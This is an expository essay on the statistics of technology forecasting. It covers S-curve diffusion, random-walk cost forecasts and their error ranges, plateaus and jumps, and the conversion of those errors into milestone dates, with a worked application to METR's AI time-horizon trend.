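Production growth cannot stay exponential forever, because a technology eventually runs out of new users. The usual description is an S-curve, in which adoption rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* tests whether forecasters can predict the whole curve from its beginning. It forecasts adoption, not cost or performance, so its errors cannot replace those of the Moore's-law forecasts.

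Wagenvoort, Lafond, Dyer and Farmer started with 1,362 time series and kept 120 technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling. They compared several formulas and preferred the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, which biologists use for growth:

yearly growth rate = k × [1 − (Y/L)^β]

Y is the current level of adoption, L is the ceiling, and k is the initial growth rate. The exponent β controls how soon growth slows. With β = 1, this is the logistic curve, the best-known S-curve, whose growth rate declines in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached. The four researchers found that a β of about 2/3 worked well for all technologies. The table shows how much of the initial growth rate remains.

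| Share of the ceiling reached | Logistic curve | Bertalanffy-Richards curve, β = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 78% |
| 25% | 75% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 37% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% |

When the study rescaled all 120 technologies to the same ceiling, starting growth rate and position in time, one curve accounted for 93% of the variation. This close fit relies on hindsight, because the study estimated each technology's ceiling from its complete history. Early in a technology's life, the ceiling is very hard to estimate. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, uses simulations to show that standard fitting methods put the ceiling too low on average, and that this can persist even after 30% of the curve is visible.

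The choice of formula is also uncertain. Farmer presented an earlier version at a Santa Fe Institute seminar that used a different formula, the Gompertz curve, on 47 technologies. In the later tests on 120 technologies, Gompertz forecasts were systematically too low and their ranges far too narrow. Wagenvoort shows that averaging the growth curves of technologies that grow at different speeds and times produces a curve that looks like Gompertz, even if none of them follows it. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argues that S-curves are best treated as empirical regularities instead of universal laws, and that fits are especially likely to be overconfident for technologies in their earliest phase.

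### Testing the S-curve forecasts

The researchers used Bayesian inference to avoid committing to one ceiling. They began with a broad distribution of plausible growth rates, noise levels and ceilings, based on the other technologies, then gave more weight to the curves that fit the forecast technology's record so far. The forecast is the spread of all the weighted curves. If the record still looks exponential, curves with very different ceilings fit it about equally well, so the range stays wide.

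They tested this with hindcasts starting when each technology had reached 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of its ceiling. For the 68 technologies with enough data at 5%, the median forecast was typically within a factor of two of the actual level, even decades ahead and in some cases nearly a century ahead. This is a good result, since adoption has to grow twentyfold to get from 5% to the ceiling. But it describes the median miss, so a large share of the forecasts missed by more.

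The test was also easier than real forecasting. The 5% point is known only in retrospect, and a forecaster working during the growth phase may not know whether a technology has reached 5% of its ceiling or 0.5%. The researchers also estimated the starting distributions, the autocorrelation of the noise and β from the full histories of the technologies they tested. They think this caused little overfitting, because the values describe the whole group rather than any one technology.

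The ranges were somewhat too narrow at the upper end, so the researchers widened them by an amount fitted to the hindcasts. Leaving out one technology at a time barely changed that amount. Simulated technologies that followed the model exactly needed almost no widening, so the real ones must depart from it. One possible reason is that the model's noise is temporary, like noise around a fixed trend line, while some real shocks last. The widening serves much the same purpose as Farmer and Lafond's θ of 0.63.

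### Solar energy in 2050

The S-curve gives a 90% range of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year for solar energy in 2050, with a median of about 85. Solar supplied 1.9 petawatt-hours in 2024, when the world generated 31 petawatt-hours of electricity from all sources. If solar kept growing by 30% a year until 2050, it would supply about 1,700 petawatt-hours, roughly 20 times all the useful energy the world consumes today. The S-curve is useful mainly because it rules out such forecasts, but the top of its range is still about 16 times the bottom.

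The width of that range depends on details of the method. The slightly earlier version in Wagenvoort's thesis has a similar median, about 80, but a range of 13 to 470, a factor of 36. Wind has the same range in both versions, 4 to 17 petawatt-hours. The thesis estimates that wind has reached 12% to 63% of its eventual ceiling and solar only 0.3% to 14%, so if those estimates are right, wind has less room to deviate from its forecast.

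Researchers disagree about whether wind's growth has started to slow. *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (Baumgärtner, 2025) found that neither solar nor wind had significantly departed from exponential growth, and that there was no reliable sign of when they would. It also concluded that many results from earlier models forecasting limits to both technologies were not robust. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) attributes such failures to overfitting, selective data and ad hoc assumptions. If the 2025 finding holds for wind, its narrow range may understate the uncertainty.

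An S-curve forecast can supply the future production that Wright's law needs. As a rough calculation, if cumulative solar production in 2050 is uncertain by the same factor of 16 as solar energy, an exponent of −0.38 makes the cost uncertain by a factor of about 2.9 from this source alone. If the two errors are independent, adding this to the 95% range for solar electricity from Way and colleagues widens the ratio between its ends from 20 to about 26. Most of the uncertainty still comes from the cost shocks and the estimated exponent. But the extra width is slightly more than the amount by which Wright's law narrowed the range for solar modules, so a forecaster who also has to predict production gets a range at least as wide as the one from Moore's law.

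## Trend breaks, sudden steps and missing failures

Production data and S-curves do little to narrow the range around a Moore's-law forecast, and that range may need to be wider or lopsided. The hindcasts used to set it cover only technologies that improved over their whole records. The formula also assumes that improvement rates never change and that yearly shocks follow a bell curve, but real technologies stall, speed up and sometimes advance in jumps.

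### The 13 technologies left out

Farmer and Lafond used 53 of their 66 series for the hindcasts. They ran a one-sided t-test on each of the 66, comparing the average yearly change with the scatter around it, and dropped any series for which the test could not rule out an average of zero at the 10% level.

Thirteen technologies failed. The logarithm of the recorded cost of nuclear electricity had risen by 0.13 a year, and crude oil, petrol, corn and cane sugar had no clear trend. Six of the 10 energy technologies failed, compared with four of the 43 chemicals. Lack of data does not explain most of the 13 failures, since the median record is 20 years long. Including these technologies would have added about 1,650 hindcasts to the 6,391.

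The t-test uses the whole record, including the years that the hindcasts predict, so nobody could have applied it in advance. Primary aluminium passed because 40 years of data were enough to distinguish an average fall of 0.02 a year from a yearly scatter of 0.08. With the same average and scatter over only five changes, it would have failed, and a forecaster at that stage could not have told it from petrol.

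Leaving out the series that fail the test does no harm if the plain random walk is right. The test depends only on a series' overall average and scatter, while a hindcast error depends on how the later years differ from the earlier ones. Under a random walk the good and bad years come in random order, so series that fail typically have normalised errors as large as those of series that pass.

The filter does matter if improvement rates change. Suppose the natural log of a cost falls by 0.10 a year for ten years and then rises by 0.10 a year for ten. The average change is zero, so the filter removes the series, including the forecasts made at the turning point. Those forecasts would have been too low by a factor of 2.7 after five years and 7.4 after ten. The filter also removes series in which the cost rises first and then falls. But few people forecast a milestone by extending a worsening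 trend, so for milestone forecasts the missing errors are mostly cases where progress was slower than forecast.

The checks on data selection can't detect this, because Farmer and Lafond drew their random halves only from the 53 technologies that had passed.

### Technologies without a record

Some technologies fail too early for anyone to test forecasts of them. People mostly tabulate the costs of products that sell, so a technology that its makers abandoned after three years is unlikely to be in a cost database. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) collected data on 26 technologies but could test forecasts on only 25, because one had a single observation.

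Nobody can measure forecast errors for technologies that left no data. The resulting bias is probably worst for technologies in their first few years. A technology that has improved steadily for six years has already outlasted many of the missing failures, although it could still stall later.

Records can also end just before a trend is likely to break. Many of the chemical series end around 1970, shortly before the 1973 oil embargo. Oil is the raw material for many of these chemicals, so the data leave out years when their costs were especially likely to jump.

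### When progress stops

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break and that their data contain several clear examples. They argue that breaks are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts, and the hindcast errors already include these breaks.

How well a forecast range covers a trend break depends on the length of the data record. Suppose the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by 0.10 a year with a volatility of 0.10, which is typical for that rate, and progress stops just after the forecast. Twenty years later, the logarithm of the cost is 2.0 above the central forecast. If the forecaster used five yearly changes, that miss is only 1.5 standard deviations, because the formula treats a rate estimated from so little data as very uncertain. With 33 changes, it is 2.6 standard deviations, and the formula gives a miss at least that large on the slow side a probability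 of about 1 in 200.

Stops look far more common than that in the cases collected in *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The paper covers 11 performance records and finds 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21. The fuel efficiency of farm tractors stopped improving in 1940 and stayed flat for the remaining 30 years of the record. Lasers raised the maximum intensity of artificial light ten-billion-fold in 16 years, but progress then stopped in 1976 for 19 years. A forecast that extended the laser trend over those 19 years would have been nearly a trillion times too high.

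AI Impacts suggests several causes of plateaus, including physical limits, designs with nothing left to refine, and falling fuel prices that gave tractor makers less reason to save fuel. Several plateaus coincide with the Second World War, which diverted research. Research effort may matter more generally. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) examines how records accumulate with the number of attempts in nine systems. If every attempt were a random draw from the same distribution, the first 1,000 attempts would produce about 7 records and the first million about 14. If every attempt had the same chance of beating the record, the number of records would grow in proportion to the attempts. The real counts fall between the two. Since records become rarer per attempt, setting the same number each year requires more and more attempts, and progress will slow if effort stops growing.

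The 18 plateaus are not a fair sample of technologies. AI Impacts identified them by eye and took eight of the 11 records from its own search for trends with sudden jumps. Many are world records, which stay flat until someone beats them.

Taken at face value, though, the counts give 18 stops in about 460 years of progress, or 4% a year. At that rate, progress has an 11% chance of stopping within three years, 32% within ten and 54% within twenty. The table adds such stops to the example technology, whose forecast is based on 15 yearly changes, and assumes that progress doesn't resume during the forecast period. It uses a starting persistence of 0.25, the direct estimate, to test whether stops could account for the higher fitted value.

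| Forecast horizon | Standard deviation, θ = 0.25 | θ = 0.25 plus stops | θ = 0.63 | Average progress lost to stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 10 years | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 20 years | 0.82 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

Even with stops this frequent, the fitted value of 0.63 gives about the right width for forecasts up to ten years ahead, which supports Farmer and Lafond. At twenty years the range is about 14% too narrow. It is also too low, because stops only slow progress, and on average they would leave the cost 1.8 times as high as the central forecast. The hindcasts had a smaller bias in the same direction at horizons beyond 11 years.

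### Jumps ahead of the trend

Trends can also break upwards. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the gain would have taken at the past rate, minus the years it actually took. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year and now reaches 800. The gain equals 100 years of progress and took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counts a jump of at least 10 years as substantial and one of at least 100 as large. A researcher then judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend rather than from a noisy or sparse one.

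In a survey last updated in 2021, AI Impacts (2015) checked 38 measures and found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress. Of these, 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. Ten events caused the 14, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. The survey started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, so AI Impacts treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. Even so, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives an average of only 0.001 large, robust jumps per measure per year, or a 2% chance for a given measure over twenty years.

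That is too rare to affect a 95% range much. Measuring jumps in years of progress also exaggerates them in slow trends. A century of progress is a factor of 2.7 for a technology that improves by about 1% a year, and a factor of 22,000 for one that improves by about 10.5% a year.

Some jumps come from how people define the measure. Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, when an aeroplane first crossed without stopping, at about four times their speed. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they did not count towards the record until they could fly far enough to cross the ocean. A forecaster who followed the speed and range of aircraft could have seen the jump coming.

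Jumps would be a bigger problem if they often changed the rate of progress too. In a random walk, a shock moves the level but doesn't change the improvement rate. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those, a rate change coincided with a jump. For example, after a new class of superconductors appeared in the 1980s, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. A forecaster who treated that discovery as a single shock would have been far too cautious about the following years. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking.

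### Faster than exponential

Whether something counts as a jump can depend on the shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace estimates it was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. The growth in warship size had been closer to the hyperbola.

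Information technology may have accelerated in a similar way. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* rejected a constant rate for all six of its long records and tried to identify the right curve. A hyperbola reaches infinity in a particular year, but the estimates of that year were too uncertain to be useful. Two straight lines on a logarithmic scale, joined at a break, fitted about as well as the hyperbola, so the data can't show whether progress accelerated gradually or abruptly. All the curves were fitted to past data and were not tested on later years, and they diverge widely when extended.

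Gradual acceleration adds little forecast error over a few years. If an improvement rate rose by 0.005 every year, which would take it from 0.10 to 0.60 in a century, a forecast from the latest five changes would underestimate performance by 6% after three years, by a factor of 1.5 after ten and by a factor of 3.5 after twenty. The volatility of a fast-improving technology would hide most of this error. At a rate of 0.30, with the volatility typical of that rate, the twenty-year miss is only about 0.4 standard deviations. Acceleration of this kind shifts the centre of a long forecast more than it changes the width.

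### Progress in steps

A performance curve can keep the same average rate of improvement for decades and still be hard to forecast if the gains arrive in a few large steps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, looked for steps in 1,739,040 records of electronic components from the catalogues of two distributors. They selected 29 capabilities by hand, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each one, they took the level that only the best 1% of each year's products reached, and defined the frontier as the highest such level so far. They counted a rise in the frontier of more than about 26% between observations as a substantial advance, and consecutive years with such advances as one episode.

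Of the 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single year. M'Hamdi and Jeong also examined 73 three-year windows that began with a substantial advance. On average, the first year accounted for 79.3% of the three-year logarithmic gain, whereas it would account for a third if progress were perfectly even.

Part of this concentration comes from the method. Windows that start with a large advance always have a strong first year. A frontier that records the best level so far also turns small ups and downs into plateaus. If the yearly figures are 100, 130, 120, 125 and 150, the frontier reads 100, 130, 130, 130 and 150. Gaps in the data can pack several years of gains into one. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they would need to compare the results with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

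A rough version of the second comparison uses M'Hamdi and Jeong's larger set of 204 capabilities, in which substantial advances occurred in 270 of 2,449 observations, or 11%. If steps of equal size occurred at random with an 11% chance each year, and nothing happened in between, 89% of episodes would last one year and the first year would supply 89% of the three-year gain. The real figures are somewhat lower, so the frontiers appear to move in rare, nearly random steps, with some gradual progress as well. The steps were also hard to predict. When M'Hamdi and Jeong added twenty indicators, such as the number of products and competition between manufacturers, their forecasts of which years would bring an advance got worse.

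Sood and colleagues built a forecasting model around such steps, with one part for the size of the next step and another for the wait before it. On the latest five years of data for their 25 technologies, it predicted performance better than traditional methods. Some of the flat stretches in their data arise because they recorded the best product so far.

### What steps do to the error formula

A hypothetical technology's cost barely moves in most years, with yearly noise of 2%, but each year it has a one-in-ten chance of falling to 37% of its previous level. Its long-run improvement rate is −0.10 and its volatility is 0.30. Even a forecaster who knows both numbers gets a one-year range of 0.5 to 1.6 times the current cost, which is far too wide in nine years out of ten and misses the drop in the tenth.

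Forecasts do much worse when the estimation window is short. A five-year window contains no step 59% of the time, and the forecaster then estimates a rate near zero and a volatility of about 0.02. The resulting 95% range for ten years ahead extends by a factor of only 1.4 either way, but the chance of at least one step in those ten years is 65%.

Farmer and Lafond tested a milder departure from the bell curve by simulating random walks whose yearly shocks followed Student t distributions with 3 or 7 degrees of freedom. With 3 degrees of freedom, a shock of more than three standard deviations occurs about five times as often as under the normal distribution. The heavy tails increased the normalised errors mostly at short horizons and had very little effect at long ones. Because the plain random walk had underestimated the real errors at long horizons too, Farmer and Lafond concluded that heavy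 tails were not the main reason for the underestimate.

This is probably because a quiet estimation window affects the two horizons differently. It produces a low estimate of volatility, so at short horizons a normal-sized future shock is very large relative to that estimate. At long horizons the estimated rate matters more, and a quiet window contains no extreme shock to distort it, so the error and the estimated volatility tend to be small together. Heavy tails may still explain why the real errors one and two years ahead were larger than predicted, even with a persistence of 0.63, but the gap could also be chance.

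The simulation does not cover long flat stretches, because Student shocks move the cost every year. Farmer and Lafond's unit costs also seem to move every year. If many of them had behaved like the invented technology, the pooled errors would have been too extreme to match a Student t curve. The pooled error distribution is therefore more trustworthy for average costs than for a record of the best performance, such as the longest METR time horizon of any AI model so far.

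### Short and long horizons

The table shows how each problem affects a range from the formula with θ = 0.63.

| Problem | 1 to 3 years | 10 to 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped and unrecorded technologies | Little effect | Too narrow on the slow side, by an unknown amount |
| Progress stops | Little effect | Width about right at 10 years, 14% too narrow at 20, and too optimistic |
| Large jumps | Less than a 1% chance | A 1% to 2% chance, perhaps followed by a faster rate |
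| Gradual acceleration | Little effect | Too pessimistic, by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5 in the example |
| Heavy-tailed shocks | Somewhat too narrow | Little effect |
| Steps after long flat periods | Too wide in most years, far too narrow in a year with a step | Far too narrow if the estimation window contains no step |

When forecasting one to three years ahead, a forecaster mainly needs to know whether the curve moves every year. If it does, the formula is about right, with a small allowance for extreme years. If it advances in steps, the chance of a step within the period is more useful than a standard deviation.

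In forecasts of ten to twenty years, allowing for stops raises the expected cost, while allowing for acceleration lowers it. In the example with stops, a forecast that the cost will fall to 14% of its present level in twenty years becomes about 25% on average. Without good evidence for either stops or acceleration, it is safer to widen the range on both sides than to shift its centre. The slow side needs more room because the filter removed some of the reversals.

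## From an error in level to an error in date

The error formula gives a range of costs for a chosen year, but a milestone forecast needs a range of years for a chosen level. The same random walk can produce both, but the range of years is lopsided. It can extend decades past the central date, and the forecast may include some chance that the technology never arrives.

### Dividing by the improvement rate

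Let μ be positive whenever a technology improves, whether its cost is falling or its performance is rising. The central date then depends on the distance to the target on the logarithmic scale, written D:

years to the target = D / μ

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the natural log of their price had been falling by 0.10 a year. For a target of $0.30, D is ln(0.82/0.30), or 1.01, so the central forecast is that the price reaches the target after 10.1 years, in 2023.

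An error in level converts to an error in time in the same way. If the logarithm of the price is 0.20 higher than expected and falls by 0.10 a year, the price will reach the target two years late. So

error in years ≈ error in the logarithm / μ

With the volatility, window and persistence that Farmer and Lafond used for solar, the standard deviation of the logarithm ten years ahead is 0.73. At an improvement of 0.10 a year in the logarithm, that converts to 7.3 years. For a technology that improves by 0.50 a year, the same 0.73 would convert to about a year and a half.

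The division is quick, but it treats early and late errors as equally likely. It puts the 95% range for the $0.30 module at 2009 to 2037, which starts four years before the forecast was made.

### Late dates stretch further

A better method is to calculate, for each future year τ, the chance that the price in that year is at or below the target:

chance = Φ[(μτ − D) / (standard deviation of the logarithm in year τ)]

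Φ is the probability that a normally distributed variable is less than a given number of standard deviations above its mean. The 25th percentile of the date is the year in which the chance reaches 25%, and the other percentiles are defined the same way.

| Percentile of the date | Years after 2013, simple division | Years after 2013, year-by-year calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | −1.9 | 3.7 |
| 25th | 5.1 | 6.4 |
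| 50th | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 75th | 15.0 | 17.1 |
| 95th | 22.1 | 44.5 |

The two methods agree on the median and differ most at the late end. To reach $0.30 by 2017, the price would have to fall far below its trend within four years, when the standard deviation of its logarithm is only 0.41. Later dates allow more time for new shocks and for an error in the estimated rate to build up, so the standard deviation grows to 1.03 by 2030.

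In the Our World in Data series, the price in 2013 dollars probably fell to $0.30 around 2020. That is three years before the central date and just inside the middle half of the year-by-year range.

### The first time a technology reaches a level

The year-by-year calculation gives the chance that a technology is past the target in a particular year. In Farmer and Lafond's comparison of solar modules with a cheaper rival, fluctuations in the rival's cost make the target uncertain, which spreads out the possible dates without moving the central date of 2024. The chance that solar is cheaper in 2030 is 72% if the rival's cost is perfectly steady and 64% if its volatility is 0.20.

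A milestone forecast usually concerns the first time a technology reaches a level, which can happen earlier. A price can dip below $0.30 for a few months and then climb back. If the improvement rate is known, shocks don't persist and the price moves continuously, the chance that it has touched the target at some point by year τ is

Φ[(μτ − D) / (K√τ)] + e^(2μD/K²) × Φ[−(μτ + D) / (K√τ)]

The second term adds the cases in which the price reached the target and then rose above it again. For solar modules, it raises the chance that the price has reached the target by the central date from 50% to 59%. Yearly averages hide most short dips, so in a yearly record the chance is only a little above 50%.

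In this simplified case, the standard deviation of the first-crossing date is exactly K√τ/μ, where τ is the central forecast of D/μ years. The simple division therefore gives the right standard deviation but the wrong shape for the distribution. For AI milestones, the first crossing is usually the one that matters, because a milestone has still been reached even if a later model is weaker.

### A chance of never arriving

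The forecaster has to estimate the rate of improvement μ, and its true value may be zero or negative. Over long horizons, expected progress and the error from a wrong rate both grow in proportion to τ. The chance that the technology has passed the target therefore levels off at the probability that the true rate is positive, which is below 100%.

For solar modules, with 33 yearly changes on record, that ceiling is 99.7%. If the forecaster had seen the same rate and volatility in only five changes, the ceiling would be 87%, leaving a 13% chance that the price never settles below $0.30. Both figures assume that the true rate is constant. They would be lower if the forecast allowed for the possibility that improvement stops, as it did for many technologies in the AI Impacts collection.

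A technology with an unfavourable rate can still reach the target briefly through a run of lucky shocks. If the price of solar modules were really rising by 0.02 a year, the chance that it would ever reach $0.30 would be e^(−2 × 0.02 × 1.01/0.0225), or about 17%.

Because the forecast includes some chance that the milestone never arrives, the average arrival date is not finite. A forecaster should therefore report a median and percentiles, and state that chance separately.

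### Faster technologies are also more volatile

If volatility were the same for every technology, fast ones would have very predictable dates, because the error in years is the error in level divided by μ. But volatility rises with speed, as the straight line through Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies showed. They also fitted a power law to the same data:

- a straight line, K = 0.02 + 0.76μ
- a power law, K = 0.51 × μ^0.72

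For technologies that improve by about 0.10 a year, as many of the chemicals do, both give a volatility of about 0.10. They diverge for technologies that improve faster, where there is little data, since only five of the 53 improved by more than 0.12 a year.

| Technology | Improvement rate | Measured volatility | Straight line | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
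| Memory chips | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

The straight line overestimates volatility for transistors and hard disks, and both the straight line and the power law underestimate it for DNA sequencing. The straight line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility and the power law for 73%, but these figures are on different scales, so they can't be used to choose between the two. A few fast-improving technologies, especially DNA sequencing, dominate the straight-line fit.

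The next table shows the standard deviation of the date for a target that the central forecast puts five years away. The calculation uses simple division and assumes six yearly changes of data and a persistence of 0.63.

| Improvement rate | Volatility fixed at 0.10 | Straight line | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.9 years | 3.7 years | 3.8 years |
| 0.50 | 0.8 years | 3.1 years | 2.4 years |
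| 1.19 | 0.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.9 years |

If volatility did not change, a technology that improves five times as fast would have a date error one-fifth as large. If volatility rises with the improvement rate, the error falls by only about a sixth under the straight-line fit and by less than 40% under the power-law fit.

Technologies that improve faster reach a given multiple sooner, so the forecast is shorter and its error in years is smaller. A tenfold improvement takes 23 years at a rate of 0.10, with a standard deviation of about 13 years. At a rate of 1.19 it takes less than two years, but the standard deviation is still between half and three-quarters of that time.

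### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known performance curve for AI, the METR time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Task length is the time a task takes a human, and the models usually work several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each one. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

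success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% METR time horizon. The 80% METR time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in early 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over one hour.

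METR (2026) describes a smooth trend from 2019 to 2025, in which the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubled about every seven months. Growth has since sped up. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

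Forecast dates have moved much earlier as a result. METR had extended the older trend to predict a METR time horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. A 40-hour working week is only about two doublings short of that. The one-month horizon would arrive in mid-2027 at 3.6 months per doubling, and in early 2028 even at seven months per doubling.

### A tenfold rise in METR time horizon

The older seven-month trend is convenient for testing the conversion because a record from 2019 to 2025 gives six yearly changes. Suppose a forecaster uses m = 6 and θ = 0.63 to estimate when the METR time horizon will reach ten times its current value.

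- Improvement rate: μ = ln 2 × 12/7 = 1.19 a year
- Central date: D/μ = ln 10 / 1.19 = 1.94 years, or 23 months
- τ + τ²/m = 1.94 + 0.63 = 2.56
- A* = 2.447 × 2.56 − 1.26 = 5.01
- Standard deviation of the logarithm: K × √(5.01/1.397) = 1.89K

Each of the two fitted curves gives a different volatility, K. For the power law, K is 0.57, which implies an error of 1.09 in the logarithm and a standard deviation of 0.9 years in the date. For the straight line, K is 0.92, which implies an error of 1.75 and a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

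Both volatilities are extrapolations. The fastest series in the database, DNA sequencing, improved by 0.84 a year in natural log, and the seven-month doubling is 1.4 times as fast. The choice of curve alone makes the two standard deviations differ by about 60%, and the database has no series that fast to show which curve fits better.

Simple division again does not show how lopsided the distribution is, so the table gives, for each year, the chance that the METR time horizon is at least ten times its starting value.

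| Years from the start | Power law (K = 0.57) | Straight line (K = 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 13% |
| 2 | 53% | 52% |
| 3 | 80% | 70% |
| 5 | 95% | 84% |
| 10 | 99% | 94% |

The middle half of the dates runs from 17 to 33 months under the power law and from 15 to 42 months under the straight line. The 95% range is about 1 to 6.4 years under the power law and less than a year to about 24 years under the straight line, with a 1% chance under the straight line that the tenfold rise never comes. These ranges treat K as known, so they are too narrow if the true volatility lies between the two values or outside them.

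The formula with persistence was derived for whole years and fails below one year, giving almost no error at half a year. This matters more at the current pace, because a tenfold rise at 3.6 months per doubling takes one year. With the same window, the standard deviation for that date is 0.4 years under the power law and 0.8 years under the straight line. The recent pace is based on fewer than six years of data, but a shorter window makes little difference one year ahead. Cutting the window to two changes widens the range by about 6%, because new shocks cause most of the error.

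### Errors in the measurement

The current METR time horizon is itself very uncertain, which the calculation so far ignores. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 25 months to go from the bottom of that interval to the top.

METR attributes much of the noise to the small number of long tasks. In its January 2026 task suite, it measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. The November update added longer tasks, but their human completion times are also mostly estimates.

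A factor-of-two error in the level always equals an error of one doubling time in the date, so errors expressed as factors are easy to convert. The table converts several differences that researchers have reported.

| Difference | Factor | Shift at 7 months per doubling | Shift at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving publicly available tasks out of the score for Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7 | 5 months | 3 months |
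| METR's usual error bars, in each direction | 2 | 7 months | 4 months |
| A systematic error in the human times | 2.3 | 8 months | 4 months |
| Requiring 80% success instead of 50%, for Claude Opus 4.6 | about 10 | 23 months | 12 months |
| Google's internal work tasks compared with estimates extended from METR's chart, at 80% success | 33 | 35 months | 18 months |

The figure of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which carries the uncertainty in human times through to the final estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, or about two months on a 23-month forecast. It could still change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, an untested possibility that would make the human times for those tasks too short. The investor Ramez Naam calculated the figure of 33, which Faisal reports.

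If every METR time horizon is too high by the same factor, a forecast of when the horizon will rise tenfold does not change, because the factor cancels. But forecasts of when it will reach 167 hours, or when AI will do a particular job, do change. A forecaster should therefore decide what level of performance the milestone needs before considering the formula. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by as much time as the central forecast gives for a tenfold rise.

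Equal proportional rises in time horizon may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the METR time horizons of 26 AI models from 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. A trend that includes the easy stretch may overstate how quickly longer time horizons will rise tenfold. This is hard to check for the step from one working week to ten because METR has few tasks that long.

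### Narrower ranges from METR's own data

Forecasters don't have to derive their ranges from other technologies. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40, which is a standard deviation of about 0.58 on a logarithmic scale. The power-law formula gives almost the same width, 0.61, for one year ahead. By November the best models had already reached about 40 hours, roughly the forecast's 80th percentile.

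Ranges fitted to METR's data alone can be much narrower. One Bayesian reanalysis of METR's task results through December 2025 gives a 95% range about 14 months wide for the date when models reach a time horizon of one working month. A comparable forecast from the formula starts at five hours, the best model's level at the time, and uses a doubling time of four months. The target is 33 times the starting value and 1.7 years away. Simple division gives a 95% range 33 months wide under the power law and 62 months wide under the straight line.

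Much of the gap comes from how each method treats an unusual result. The Bayesian model fits a smooth trend through the AI models' abilities and gives each AI model its own deviation from that trend. If one AI model is unusually good, the Bayesian model predicts that the next one will fall back to the trend, whereas the random walk treats the gain as permanent. The Bayesian model is therefore a case of the fixed line with temporary noise, and its errors barely accumulate.

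The rest comes from volatility. A random walk at that pace produces a 14-month range if K is about 0.36. The power law gives a K of 0.86, and the straight line gives 1.60. METR's record looks much steadier than older technologies would suggest for something improving so fast, though six years is a short time and may not include a bad year.

The 14-month range also holds only if the shape of the trend is known. The same reanalysis tried four shapes, including a curve that speeds up and one that levels off. All fitted the past data about equally well, but they gave very different dates, and the curve that levels off almost never reached the one-month milestone. A forecaster who gave some weight to each shape would have a range much wider than 14 months.

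## Whether past technologies should set the width for AI

A date range fitted to METR's own data can be 14 months wide when one based on forecast errors for older technologies is 33 months or more. Which to use depends on whether trend forecasts for AI miss by about as much as those for solar modules, chemicals and memory chips.

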